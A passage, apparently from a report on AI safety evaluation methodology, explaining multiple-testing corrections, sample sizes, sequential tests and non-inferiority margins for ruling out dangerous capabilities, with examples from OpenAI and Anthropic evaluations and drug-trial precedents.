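A single pass can justify clearance in a bottleneck assessment. If an attack has five essential steps, a developer could test the model on all five and clear it if it passes any one test, where a pass means the developer has ruled out useful help with that step.

This rule needs a correction for multiple tests, because a model at the threshold on all five steps has five chances of a false pass. If the tests are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the model will falsely pass at least one 11.9% of the time. With 20 tests, the figure is 40%.

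Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's ICML 2026 paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, proposes two corrections for testing several capabilities at once, both of which use p-values. In a rule-out test, the p-value is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would produce a result at least as reassuring as the one observed.

- **Bonferroni** divides the error rate by the number of tests. With five tests and an overall rate of 2.5%, one of the p-values has to be 0.5% or less.
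- **Simes** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with a rising series of limits, here 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. The model passes if any p-value is at or below its own limit.

Suppose the five p-values are 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.4%, 3% and 20%. None is below 0.5%, so the model fails with Bonferroni. With Simes, several fairly strong results can be enough together even if none is enough alone. The model passes here because the third p-value, 1.4%, is below the third limit of 1.5%.

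Simes is never harder to pass than Bonferroni, but it shows only that the model falls short on at least one of the steps, not which one. The developer could not use the result above to claim that the model can't help with, say, growing a virus. Simes can also allow too many errors if the tests tend to give opposite results, whereas Bonferroni works however the tests are related. In AI evaluations, results are more likely to err in the same direction, because the same team uses the same prompts and tools throughout. Simes usually keeps errors within the limit in that case, but neither correction helps if the shared tools are so poor that all five tests miss the capability.

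A developer may also use each result separately, for example by removing its biology filters if the model passes the biology test and its cyber filters if the model passes the cyber test. A model at the threshold in ten areas would then lose at least one set of filters by mistake 22% of the time. If a regulator wants to limit the chance of any such mistake to 2.5%, the developer should use the Bonferroni correction, since the developer has to know which filters it can safely remove.

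### The GPT-4 biology study

Both corrections make it harder to clear a model in a rule-out test, but harder to find a model dangerous in a superiority test, where the null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 people at student level. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everybody worked on five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

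OpenAI tested for a difference on every measure and every task, separately for experts and students, and found none that was significant after a Bonferroni correction. It reported that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", but also called the result inconclusive. It noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

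The correction was probably severe. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI counted all of them and started from a 5% error rate, each comparison had to reach 0.1%. If GPT-4 had a real effect that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about 27% of the time.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons and report whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test. By correcting for unnecessary comparisons, it had under-reported the risk, probably by accident. Walsh (2024) recounted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics came to object mainly to the correction.

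Marcus was right about the correction, but some of his evidence is weak. He compared the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coin flips landing the same way, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include stronger biologists would tend to do better on every one. He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 on one task, against one of 25 without it. A difference at least that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

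Even without the correction, OpenAI would have needed a margin to support the words "at most". It could have decided beforehand that an increase of, say, 1.5 points in total accuracy would be worrying, then compared that figure with the upper end of one confidence interval.

OpenAI recognised much of the problem, writing that common statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, while in risk evaluations false negatives may be far more harmful. It also said that more work was needed to determine what size of effect would be meaningful. Marcus recommended a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which the researchers commit to publicly before they collect the data. That remains good advice, provided the test compares the effect with a margin.

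Newer guidance carries the same risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets an error rate of 0.5%, much stricter than usual, for novel causal claims. This makes sense for a claim that AI improves doctors' diagnoses. In a safety trial, it would make dangerous uplift harder to establish, and a company that took the lack of such a finding as evidence of safety would clear dangerous models more often. The strict rate should apply to the claim that uplift is below the margin.

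### Snapshots and retries

A company may test the same model many times during training. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots (copies saved at different points) of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, including versions without safety training. It gave its decision-makers all the snapshots' scores and called this approach conservative, and the arithmetic supports that. If a company tests ten snapshots that are all at the threshold and clears the model when any one passes, the false clearance rate rises from 2.5% to 22%. If it requires all ten to pass, the rate stays at or below 2.5%.

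In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model had to train a controller for a four-legged robot, and the threshold was a score of 1. The released version of Sonnet 4 scored only 0.35, but an earlier snapshot had scored right at the threshold. The system card mostly presents scores from the released models, so readers would have missed this if Anthropic had not mentioned it.

Using the highest score increases false alarms. If ten snapshots are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score will exceed the true rate by about 4.6 points on average. A company can retest the best snapshot on new tasks to find out how much of its lead was luck, as long as the company plans this beforehand and uses the new result whatever it is.

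Retries are more dangerous because each can look reasonable on its own. A developer whose model fails may find a fault in the grading, fix it and run the trial again. Even if the fault is real, a developer who looks for faults only after a failure gives a model at the threshold a new 2.5% chance of passing with each retry. Over five independent trials, the model's chance of passing at least once is 12%. Developers should look for faults before they see the scores, count every run, and divide the permitted error among the runs they plan to allow.

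### Early stopping and Wald's test

Checking the results while a trial is still running also raises the false clearance rate. If researchers check five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the model passes at the 2.5% level, the rate is about 7%. The FDA tells companies to specify a standard for each interim decision that keeps the overall rate at the intended level. With five checks, testing at about the 0.8% level each time keeps the overall rate at 2.5%. Stopping early because the model clearly will not pass needs no correction, since it cannot produce a false clearance.

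The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to check after every single observation. His sequential probability ratio test, developed during the Second World War, compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds at 20% of tasks and an acceptable one at 10%, and that the developer wants a false clearance rate of 2.5% and an 80% chance of clearing the acceptable model. The test works as follows:

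1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each failed task, multiply the ratio by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, because failure is more likely with the acceptable model. After each success, multiply it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.
3. Clear the model if the ratio reaches 0.8/0.025 = 32.
4. Stop without clearing it if the ratio falls to 0.2/0.975 = 0.205.
5. Otherwise, give the model another task.

A model that fails 30 tasks in a row is cleared, and each success adds about six to the number of failures required. If the model succeeds on the first three tasks, the test ends without clearing it. Wald's approximate formulas give an average test length of 67 tasks for the acceptable model and 33 for the dangerous one. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 108 tasks for either model.

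The 38% saving in trials for the acceptable model is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that a sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports that a model lacked a capability had too little data to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. A more efficient test would help, particularly for agent tasks that take hours of expensive computing.

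The 40% is only an average, and a particular run can last longer than the fixed test, so the developer needs to plan a maximum length and what happens if the test reaches it. The tasks must come in random order, because a model given the hardest 30 first might be cleared before reaching one it could do. The success rate from a test that stopped early is also misleading. A model cleared after 30 straight failures has an observed rate of 0%, though its true rate might well be 5% or 10%. The method suits automated tasks much better than laboratory trials, where dozens of people work at the same time for weeks and nobody knows the early results until most of the money is spent.

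### Retiring a test or moving the line

In the data-deduplication test, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the limit of 20%. The limit was meant to rule out the ability to do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. After reporting the scores, Anthropic wrote that it considered the test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation."

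There is a good case for retiring tests that have become too easy. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* notes that models can saturate a benchmark without being dangerous. Anthropic used the deduplication test only as a checkpoint and had harder tests for the next threshold. On the other checkpoint test, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 difficult software problems, which was below the 50% limit.

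But Opus 4 failed two attempts in three, so a stronger model could have scored much higher, and "saturated" is the wrong word for the test. The test also remained valid when the models exceeded the limit, because a rule-out test must be able to show that an ability has not been ruled out. The models were further from passing than their scores suggest, since ruling out a 20% success rate with a 2.5% error rate would have required at most 3 successes in 46 attempts. The accurate conclusion was that the test had not ruled out the ability and that Anthropic was relying on other evidence.

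Anthropic treated a flaw in a more reassuring test differently. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the limit of 0.6 and below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's score of 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, but said that prompts designed mainly for Sonnet 3.7 might explain some of the gap, which is a sign of weak elicitation. Anthropic still counted the low score as evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Opus 4 might have stayed under 0.6 even with better prompts, but a company that drops tests for being too easy should be equally ready to drop tests that may understate a model's ability.

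A developer can retire a test without changing the pass-fail threshold if it follows three rules. The result still counts for the model that prompted the retirement. The developer sets the limit for the replacement test before running any model on it. Until a model passes the replacement, the capability remains undecided. If the developer instead drops the test and clears the same model on the remaining tests, it has in effect raised the threshold after seeing the score.

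### What to fix in advance

Most of these problems come from choices that a developer can still make after it has seen some results.

| Choice to settle before testing | What a developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The error rate, with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it | Choose a rate at which the model passes |
| Whether clearance requires every test, any test or a set number | Describe a mixed result as a pass |
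| The number of snapshots, retries and interim checks | Keep testing until the model passes |
| The versions of the model, its tools and the grader | Replace the grader after a bad score |
| The conditions for dropping a test or a participant | Drop only the alarming results |

The grader is easy to overlook because many developers now use an AI model to mark answers and replace it whenever a better one appears. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of the same models grade the same research proposals. With one pair, changing the version replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the newer version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. It still wrote sensible comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new grader with about 200 gradings of known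 examples before relying on it.

Several reporting standards cover parts of the table. Medical journals use CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials. Under its extension for non-inferiority trials, researchers should state the margin and explain how they chose it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological question sets. Companies should report which results would rule a capability in or out, how many times they ran the test, how uncertain the scores are, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. They should also state whether they registered that last point in advance. The 2026 principles for randomised trials cover uplift trials in more detail than STREAM does. Under these principles, researchers should plan how to handle multiple outcomes and keep the same model version throughout.

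A reporting checklist cannot make a company choose a sensible error rate, and McCaslin and colleagues state that theirs measures the quality of the report, not of the evaluation. It would still improve on current reporting. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of attempts. People outside the company need both numbers to calculate a confidence interval.

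A developer can change a fixed test plan as long as the changes are visible. Zhang and Yang locked their plan in six stages and made 17 amendments, recording each one before they saw the results it affected. A developer could do the same when a new tool appears or a task turns out to be broken. This would address the objection that a fixed plan will soon be out of date, which Anthropic raised when it stopped specifying its tests in advance and which other companies may raise too.

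Secrecy is a harder problem, since a detailed plan for a biology test might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. The same body could receive the test plan before the first result and confirm afterwards that the company followed it.

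## How many trials or participants are needed

The plan should also include the sample size. It can range from 17 attempts to tens of thousands of people, depending mainly on how low the limit is and how close the model's true rate is to that limit.

### When every attempt fails

A model with a success rate of *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* with a 5% false clearance rate, a developer needs enough failures to bring this probability down to 0.05:

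*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. With the stricter 2.5% error rate, the numbers are 368 and 3,688.

The same formula gives an upper bound after the test. If all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

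The limit should be lower the more often an attacker can try. If an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts and recognise a success, a 0.1% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 10%, the developer needs about 28,400 trials without a success, or about 28 for every attempt the attacker can make.

This many attempts is feasible when each one is cheap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 700,000 samples to look for new kinds of failure. If no new kind appeared ten or more times, the researchers could conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases, assuming their search would find any kind that common. But 28,400 attempts would be far too expensive for agent tasks that take hours each.

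### When the model sometimes succeeds

A developer can still clear a model that succeeds a few times. In the exact binomial test, a model with *k* successes in *n* attempts passes if a model exactly at the limit *c* would do that well or worse with a probability no greater than the permitted error rate *α*. With C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* attempts out of *n*, the condition is

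Σ C(*n*, *i*) *c*ⁱ(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ *α*, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

The table applies this to a limit of 1% with a 5% error rate. The last three columns give the chance of clearing models whose true rates are below the limit.

| Successes allowed | Attempts | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% | 13% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | nearly 100% | 82% | 22% |

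The 299-attempt test is the smallest that can rule out a 1% success rate, but it would fail most models whose true rate is half that. A developer who expects a few successes should plan a larger test that allows for them.

The required number of attempts grows quickly as the model's true success rate approaches the limit. With a 20% limit, a 2.5% error rate and 80% power, a model that never succeeds needs only 17 attempts. A model with a true rate of 10% needs about 108, one at 15% needs about 470, and one at 19% needs about 12,400. Developers can therefore clear very weak models with few attempts, but for a model just below the limit, adding safeguards may cost less than testing.

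Grading errors can also raise the number of attempts needed. Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of real successes but also marks 5% of failures as successes. A model that never succeeds will appear to succeed 5% of the time, and a model at the 1% limit will appear to succeed 5.85% of the time. Distinguishing the two with 80% power takes about 4,500 attempts, even if the developer knows the grader's error rates exactly. Far fewer attempts are needed if a person checks every success the grader reports, because this removes the false successes. In that case, 332 attempts without a confirmed success are enough to rule out a 1% success rate, even allowing for the real successes the grader misses.

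### Kaur's audit of eight test sets

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used safety test sets. Most test whether a model gives harmful responses, not whether it has a dangerous capability, but the arithmetic is the same. XSTest, the smallest, has 250 prompts; AdvBench has 520; and the version of SafetyBench that Kaur examined has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model produces no harmful responses, for different true rates of harmful responses.

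| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight sets have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A developer whose model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench can report an upper bound of 0.57% (about one in 174), which is more informative than reporting zero.

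Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than putting a limit on the rate of one. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur estimates that the existing prompt sets give between 15% and 59% power.

Kaur's conclusion that the test sets are adequate for common harms is less secure than the conclusion that they are inadequate for rare ones. Kaur treats every prompt as independent, although test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur also includes two sets that measure something else: XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Correcting for either problem would make the sets look less adequate.

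### Attempts that are not independent

If a model can do one task and not another, ten more attempts at each will mostly repeat what the first attempts showed. Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With *m* attempts per task, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

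1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 2,400 responses to 120 prompts, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation *ρ* was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. More responses to the same prompts would have added little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by *ρ*, which here is 465.

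The correlation can be much higher when test writers generate many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has many questions for each underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so the test gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model scoring 75%, the margin of error rose from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

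Dependence also makes a run of failures less reassuring. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts in a test of 30 tasks with 10 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of 1% would do this 4.9% of the time. If the correlation is 0.3, and success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution (a standard model for such data), it would do so about 27% of the time. Reducing the chance to 5% would take 70 tasks with 10 attempts each. Putting the effective sample size of 81 into the zero-event formula gives 44%, so Kaur advises against this shortcut and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

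Whether a developer needs new tasks or more attempts at the same ones depends on the claim. To claim that a model rarely succeeds at cyberattacks in general, the developer needs many different tasks, because they represent all the targets an attacker might choose. If the claim is that a model cannot get through one particular bottleneck, the developer needs many fresh attempts at that bottleneck, because an attacker would retry it too. Differences between tasks don't matter for this claim, so the developer can count each independent attempt as a full observation. Many claims need both, since an attacker may choose among targets and retry each one.

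Developers' reports often leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results. The OpenAI result it selected came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each scored on the best of 30 attempts, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the rule of three.

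The result of a non-inferiority test can depend on whether runs or tasks are counted as the independent units. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, used a margin of 0.10 for the difference in average reward and ran six variants of an experiment on the same 15 tasks, giving 90 paired runs. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval from −0.089 to 0.089, which is inside the margin. Treating each task as one unit moved the upper end to 0.100, and the researchers concluded that 15 tasks were too few to show non-inferiority.

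### Two groups of people

Uplift trials need more data because both success rates are uncertain. Let *p*₀ be the success rate without the model, *p*₁ the rate with it, *r* the true ratio between them and *R* the margin. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed ratio is approximately

√{[(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₁)/*p*₁]/*n*}.

To pass with a 2.5% error rate, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors below ln *R*. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true value must be another 0.842 standard errors lower. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

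*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₁)/*p*₁] / (ln *R* − ln *r*)².

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. If a model gives no uplift and the margin is 2, the formula gives

7.85 × (14.15 + 14.15)/0.48 ≈ 460 people per group.

If 30% succeeded without the model, 76 people per group would be enough, about as many as Hong and colleagues had. The formula is only a rough approximation when few successes are expected, so planners should check small trials by simulation.

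| Margin | True uplift | People per group, 6.6% baseline | People per group, 30% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 184 | 30 |
| 2 | None | 460 | 76 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1,480 | 229 |
| 1.5 | None | 1,350 | 223 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 39,500 | 6,100 |

*Superiority and non-inferiority* notes that planners of drug trials usually assume the two treatments are equally effective. It is risky to make the corresponding assumption for AI, that the model gives no uplift. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate of uplift across tasks was 1.42, and a trial with 460 people per group would clear a model with a true uplift of 1.4 only about 35% of the time.

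A trial that large would also be very expensive. Each participant in Hong and colleagues' study had 39 four-hour sessions. On that schedule, 920 people would spend more than 140,000 hours in the laboratory, or about 70 years of full-time work.

The sample size also depends on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. With a 6.6% baseline, a margin of 6.6 percentage points and a twofold margin both put the limit at 13.2%, but the difference needs only about 220 people per group, while the ratio needs 460. The ratio needs more because its limit is twice the baseline, so an error of 1 point in the baseline moves the limit by 2 points. Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, warn that researchers sometimes overlook this effect on sample size. A developer shouldn't choose the difference just because it needs fewer people,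 though. If the baseline turns out to be 2% instead of 6.6%, a margin of 6.6 points would allow a more than fourfold increase.

Wrong guesses about the baseline are common, and they can leave a trial underpowered. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At that rate, a trial with a twofold margin would need about 141 people per group for 80% power. At the 6.6% they observed, a trial of that size would have 34% power.

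The FDA suggests monitoring the overall event rate during a trial, without looking at the groups separately, and enlarging the trial if the rate is too low. The European Medicines Agency warns in its draft that changing the sample size this way can substantially raise the false positive rate of a non-inferiority trial, and advises against it unless researchers use special methods that prevent the increase. A developer can avoid the problem by running a pilot study first. It can also state in advance what the margin will be for each possible baseline, as *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* recommends.

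### The size of published trials

Most published uplift trials are much smaller than these calculations require. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists trials with 8, 10 and 25 people per group, and one with four to six teams per group. With a yes-or-no outcome, a 30% baseline and no true uplift, a trial with 25 people per group would have 80% power only for a margin of about 3.4. Since 3.4 times 30% is more than 100%, such a trial could hardly rule out anything. Several of the trials used graded scores, which need fewer people, but groups of 8 or 10 are small even for those.

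The underpowered tests of models that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found have the same weakness. It is easy to miss because a low observed rate looks reassuring at any sample size. For example, 3 successes in 30 attempts and 30 in 300 are both 10%, but the 95% upper bounds are about 27% and 14%, so only the larger test rules out a 20% rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, with fivefold as their example. With a 6.6% baseline, this takes only about 53 people per group. If the planning assumptions are right, a superiority test with 95% power misses a fivefold uplift 5% of the time. A non-inferiority test with a fivefold margin and a 5% false clearance rate gives the same protection.

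If the baseline is lower than expected, the superiority and non-inferiority tests both lose power, but this leads to more missed dangers with the superiority test and only more false alarms with the non-inferiority test. Vaccaro and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending equivalence tests whenever a difference is not significant, so that any claim of safety depends on bounds set in advance.

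### Designs that need fewer people

The easiest way to narrow the interval without adding participants is to choose tasks of moderate difficulty. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of each group succeeded at cell culture, and the 95% interval for the ratio was about 0.97 to 1.60, whereas the interval for the main outcome reached 2.62 with the same participants. But keeping cells alive is only an early step towards making a virus, and a model might help much more with a later one. Tasks can also be too easy for a ratio margin, since a success rate of 55% cannot double.

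Graded scores reduce the number of participants needed even further. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the internet group's written plans scored 25% ± 13%. If the ± is a standard deviation, a trial with a margin of 2 and no true uplift would need only about 9 people per group. If it is a 95% interval for the average, the trial would need about 21 per group. A trial with a yes-or-no outcome and a 25% success rate would need 98 per group. But a small rise in the average score can mean a much larger rise in the number of working plans, so a developer using scores should set a stricter margin.

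Each participant can also work both with and without the model, in random order. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, this takes a quarter as many people as two separate groups, though each person does twice the work. But people learn from the first task, especially if they picked up a method from the model that they can reuse without it. This would shrink the measured uplift and make the model more likely to pass. The design suits short, unrelated problems better than an eight-week laboratory course. A safer alternative is to test everyone beforehand and adjust for the results, which cuts the required sample by 25% if the test has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score.

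Researchers can also pool several tasks, as Hong and colleagues did in their combined estimate. Five tasks per person provide less than five times the information of one, because a skilled person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between a person's results on different tasks is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the five tasks are worth about 2.3 independent ones. The pooled average could also hide a large uplift on the one step that stops most attackers. The developer should report each task separately and treat a large uplift on any essential step as a reason not to clear the model, even if the pooled result passes.

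### When the required sample is out of reach

A developer that cannot afford the required sample can still report what its trial ruled out. With 100 people per group, a 6.6% baseline and no true uplift, a trial has 80% power to rule out an increase of about 4.4-fold. That result is useful to publish, but it doesn't clear a model if the margin was 2-fold. In that case, the developer should keep the margin and apply the safeguards.

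For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that no feasible number of clean results could clear the model, and name the other evidence they rely on. One source of evidence is a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a procedure brings out harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it brings out no harm in one attempt, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless responses from a test set in which dangerous models respond harmfully 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. Skilled red-teaming may therefore be a better use of money than thousands of extra prompts, provided the developer has measured those rates instead of assuming them.

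Another option is to estimate a rare event in stages. *SCARCE* (2026) measures how close a model's responses come to a failure, then multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. Direct sampling needs about ten million samples to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 reasonably well. With five stages and 1,000 samples at each, the staged method needs about 5,000. But it depends on a learned measure of closeness to failure. If a model can fail in a way that this measure doesn't capture, the estimate will be too low, and the small sample is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

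Developers can also use earlier evidence to reduce the number of new trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no events should include what they already know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If earlier evidence counted as 200 trials without an event, a developer would need only about 100 more to rule out a 1% rate. Counting it this way would be reasonable if it came from the same model with the same tools. It is much harder to justify for a new model, because the developer would be assuming much of what the test is meant to show.

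Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier human trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set threshold. This could eventually save a lot of money, but there is too little data for a reliable prediction now. They list only nine public evaluations, which use different tasks and scoring methods, and several have no published effect size. Companies could help by running fewer, larger trials on shared tasks. Four companies with 115 people per group each could together reach 460 per group, which each company might not pay for alone.

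## Choosing a baseline that does not drift

Companies that pool their trials, or compare this year's trial with last year's, have to assume that people without the model had the same baseline performance in each trial. This corresponds to the constancy assumption in drug trials, that the comparator still works as well as it used to.

### When the comparator's effect changes

FDA uses heart failure as an example of the problem. Trials repeatedly showed that ACE inhibitors reduce deaths when doctors add them to diuretics and, in many cases, digoxin. Since then, beta blockers and spironolactone have also become standard treatments. Nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would still save as many lives among patients who already take all of these other drugs.

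Suppose an old drug once prevented 10 deaths per 100 patients, and a new drug has to keep half of that benefit, so the margin is 5 extra deaths per 100. Better background treatment has since cut the old drug's benefit to 4 deaths per 100. If patients on the new drug have 4.5 more deaths per 100 than patients on the old one, the new drug is still within the margin, even though it is worse than no drug.

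Constancy can also fail because the patients differ. The CAPRIE trial compared clopidogrel with aspirin in 19,185 people with a previous heart attack, a previous stroke or peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs). Other researchers combined it with 41 earlier aspirin trials and calculated that clopidogrel was better than a placebo, with a p-value below one in a million. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials: design concepts and issues*, warn against relying on that figure. Clopidogrel significantly beat aspirin only in patients with peripheral arterial disease, and the earlier trials had shown no significant benefit of aspirin over placebo in such patients. The p-value does not account for the possibility that aspirin may not work in that group.

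The FDA warns that a non-inferiority trial may not be feasible if medical practice has changed too much. The European Medicines Agency asks for a stricter margin when planners expect the comparator's effect to differ somewhat from its effect in earlier trials. It also wants a check after the trial, because the margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator did not perform as planners assumed.

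An AI developer can easily copy that check by comparing its internet group with those in earlier trials. Suppose earlier groups scored 25% and the new one scores 40% on the same tasks. Either the participants are stronger or the internet has become more helpful. A 2.8-fold uplift used to mean a score of 70% but would now mean 112%, so no score could exceed the old ratio margin.

### Biocreep

A non-inferiority trial can let through a drug slightly worse than its comparator. If that drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, and this repeats, regulators may eventually approve one no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and artificial valves, which manufacturers often test only against the previous generation. Some of those trials allowed relative margins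 above 1.5. Three generations at a margin of 1.5 would permit 3.4 times the original complication rate.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. Each series began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug. Patients on placebo suffered the outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, and each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. They counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was no more than 1.1 times the drug's rate.

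| Conditions in the simulation | Series in which an ineffective drug won approval |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | At most 6% |
| Effects vary at random from trial to trial | At most 13% |
| Effects decline steadily | At most 16% |
| Effects decline, and new drugs tend to be slightly worse than the current standard | 23% in one setting |
| Effects decline, and analysts ignore the uncertainty in the comparator's effect | Up to 48% |

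With constant effects and correct statistics, biocreep was rare. In many settings it never occurred, partly because some new drugs were better than the old ones, so the standard of treatment rose as often as it fell. When effects declined steadily, larger trials gave less protection than usual. Even with five times as many events per trial, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 10% of series. Biocreep was also more likely when the first trial had overestimated the first drug's benefit, since every later comparison depended on that estimate.

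Simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson suggest that biocreep is harder to prevent than D'Agostino and colleagues believe. D'Agostino and colleagues consider it a real danger but "easy to address" by always comparing a new drug with the best existing one. The simulations tested two rules for choosing the comparison drug. One chose the drug with the highest estimated effect, and the other chose whichever drug would make it easiest for an ineffective new drug to pass. When drug effects were constant, the two rules produced almost the same number of bad approvals. Nobody knows which drug is truly best, and a drug may have the highest estimate by chance.

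A better remedy is to base margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials instead of its result in an earlier comparison with another drug. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends this approach. It keeps the chain of comparisons short, but it still depends on constancy, the assumption that the comparator's effect relative to placebo has not changed since those trials.

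### Small steps between AI models

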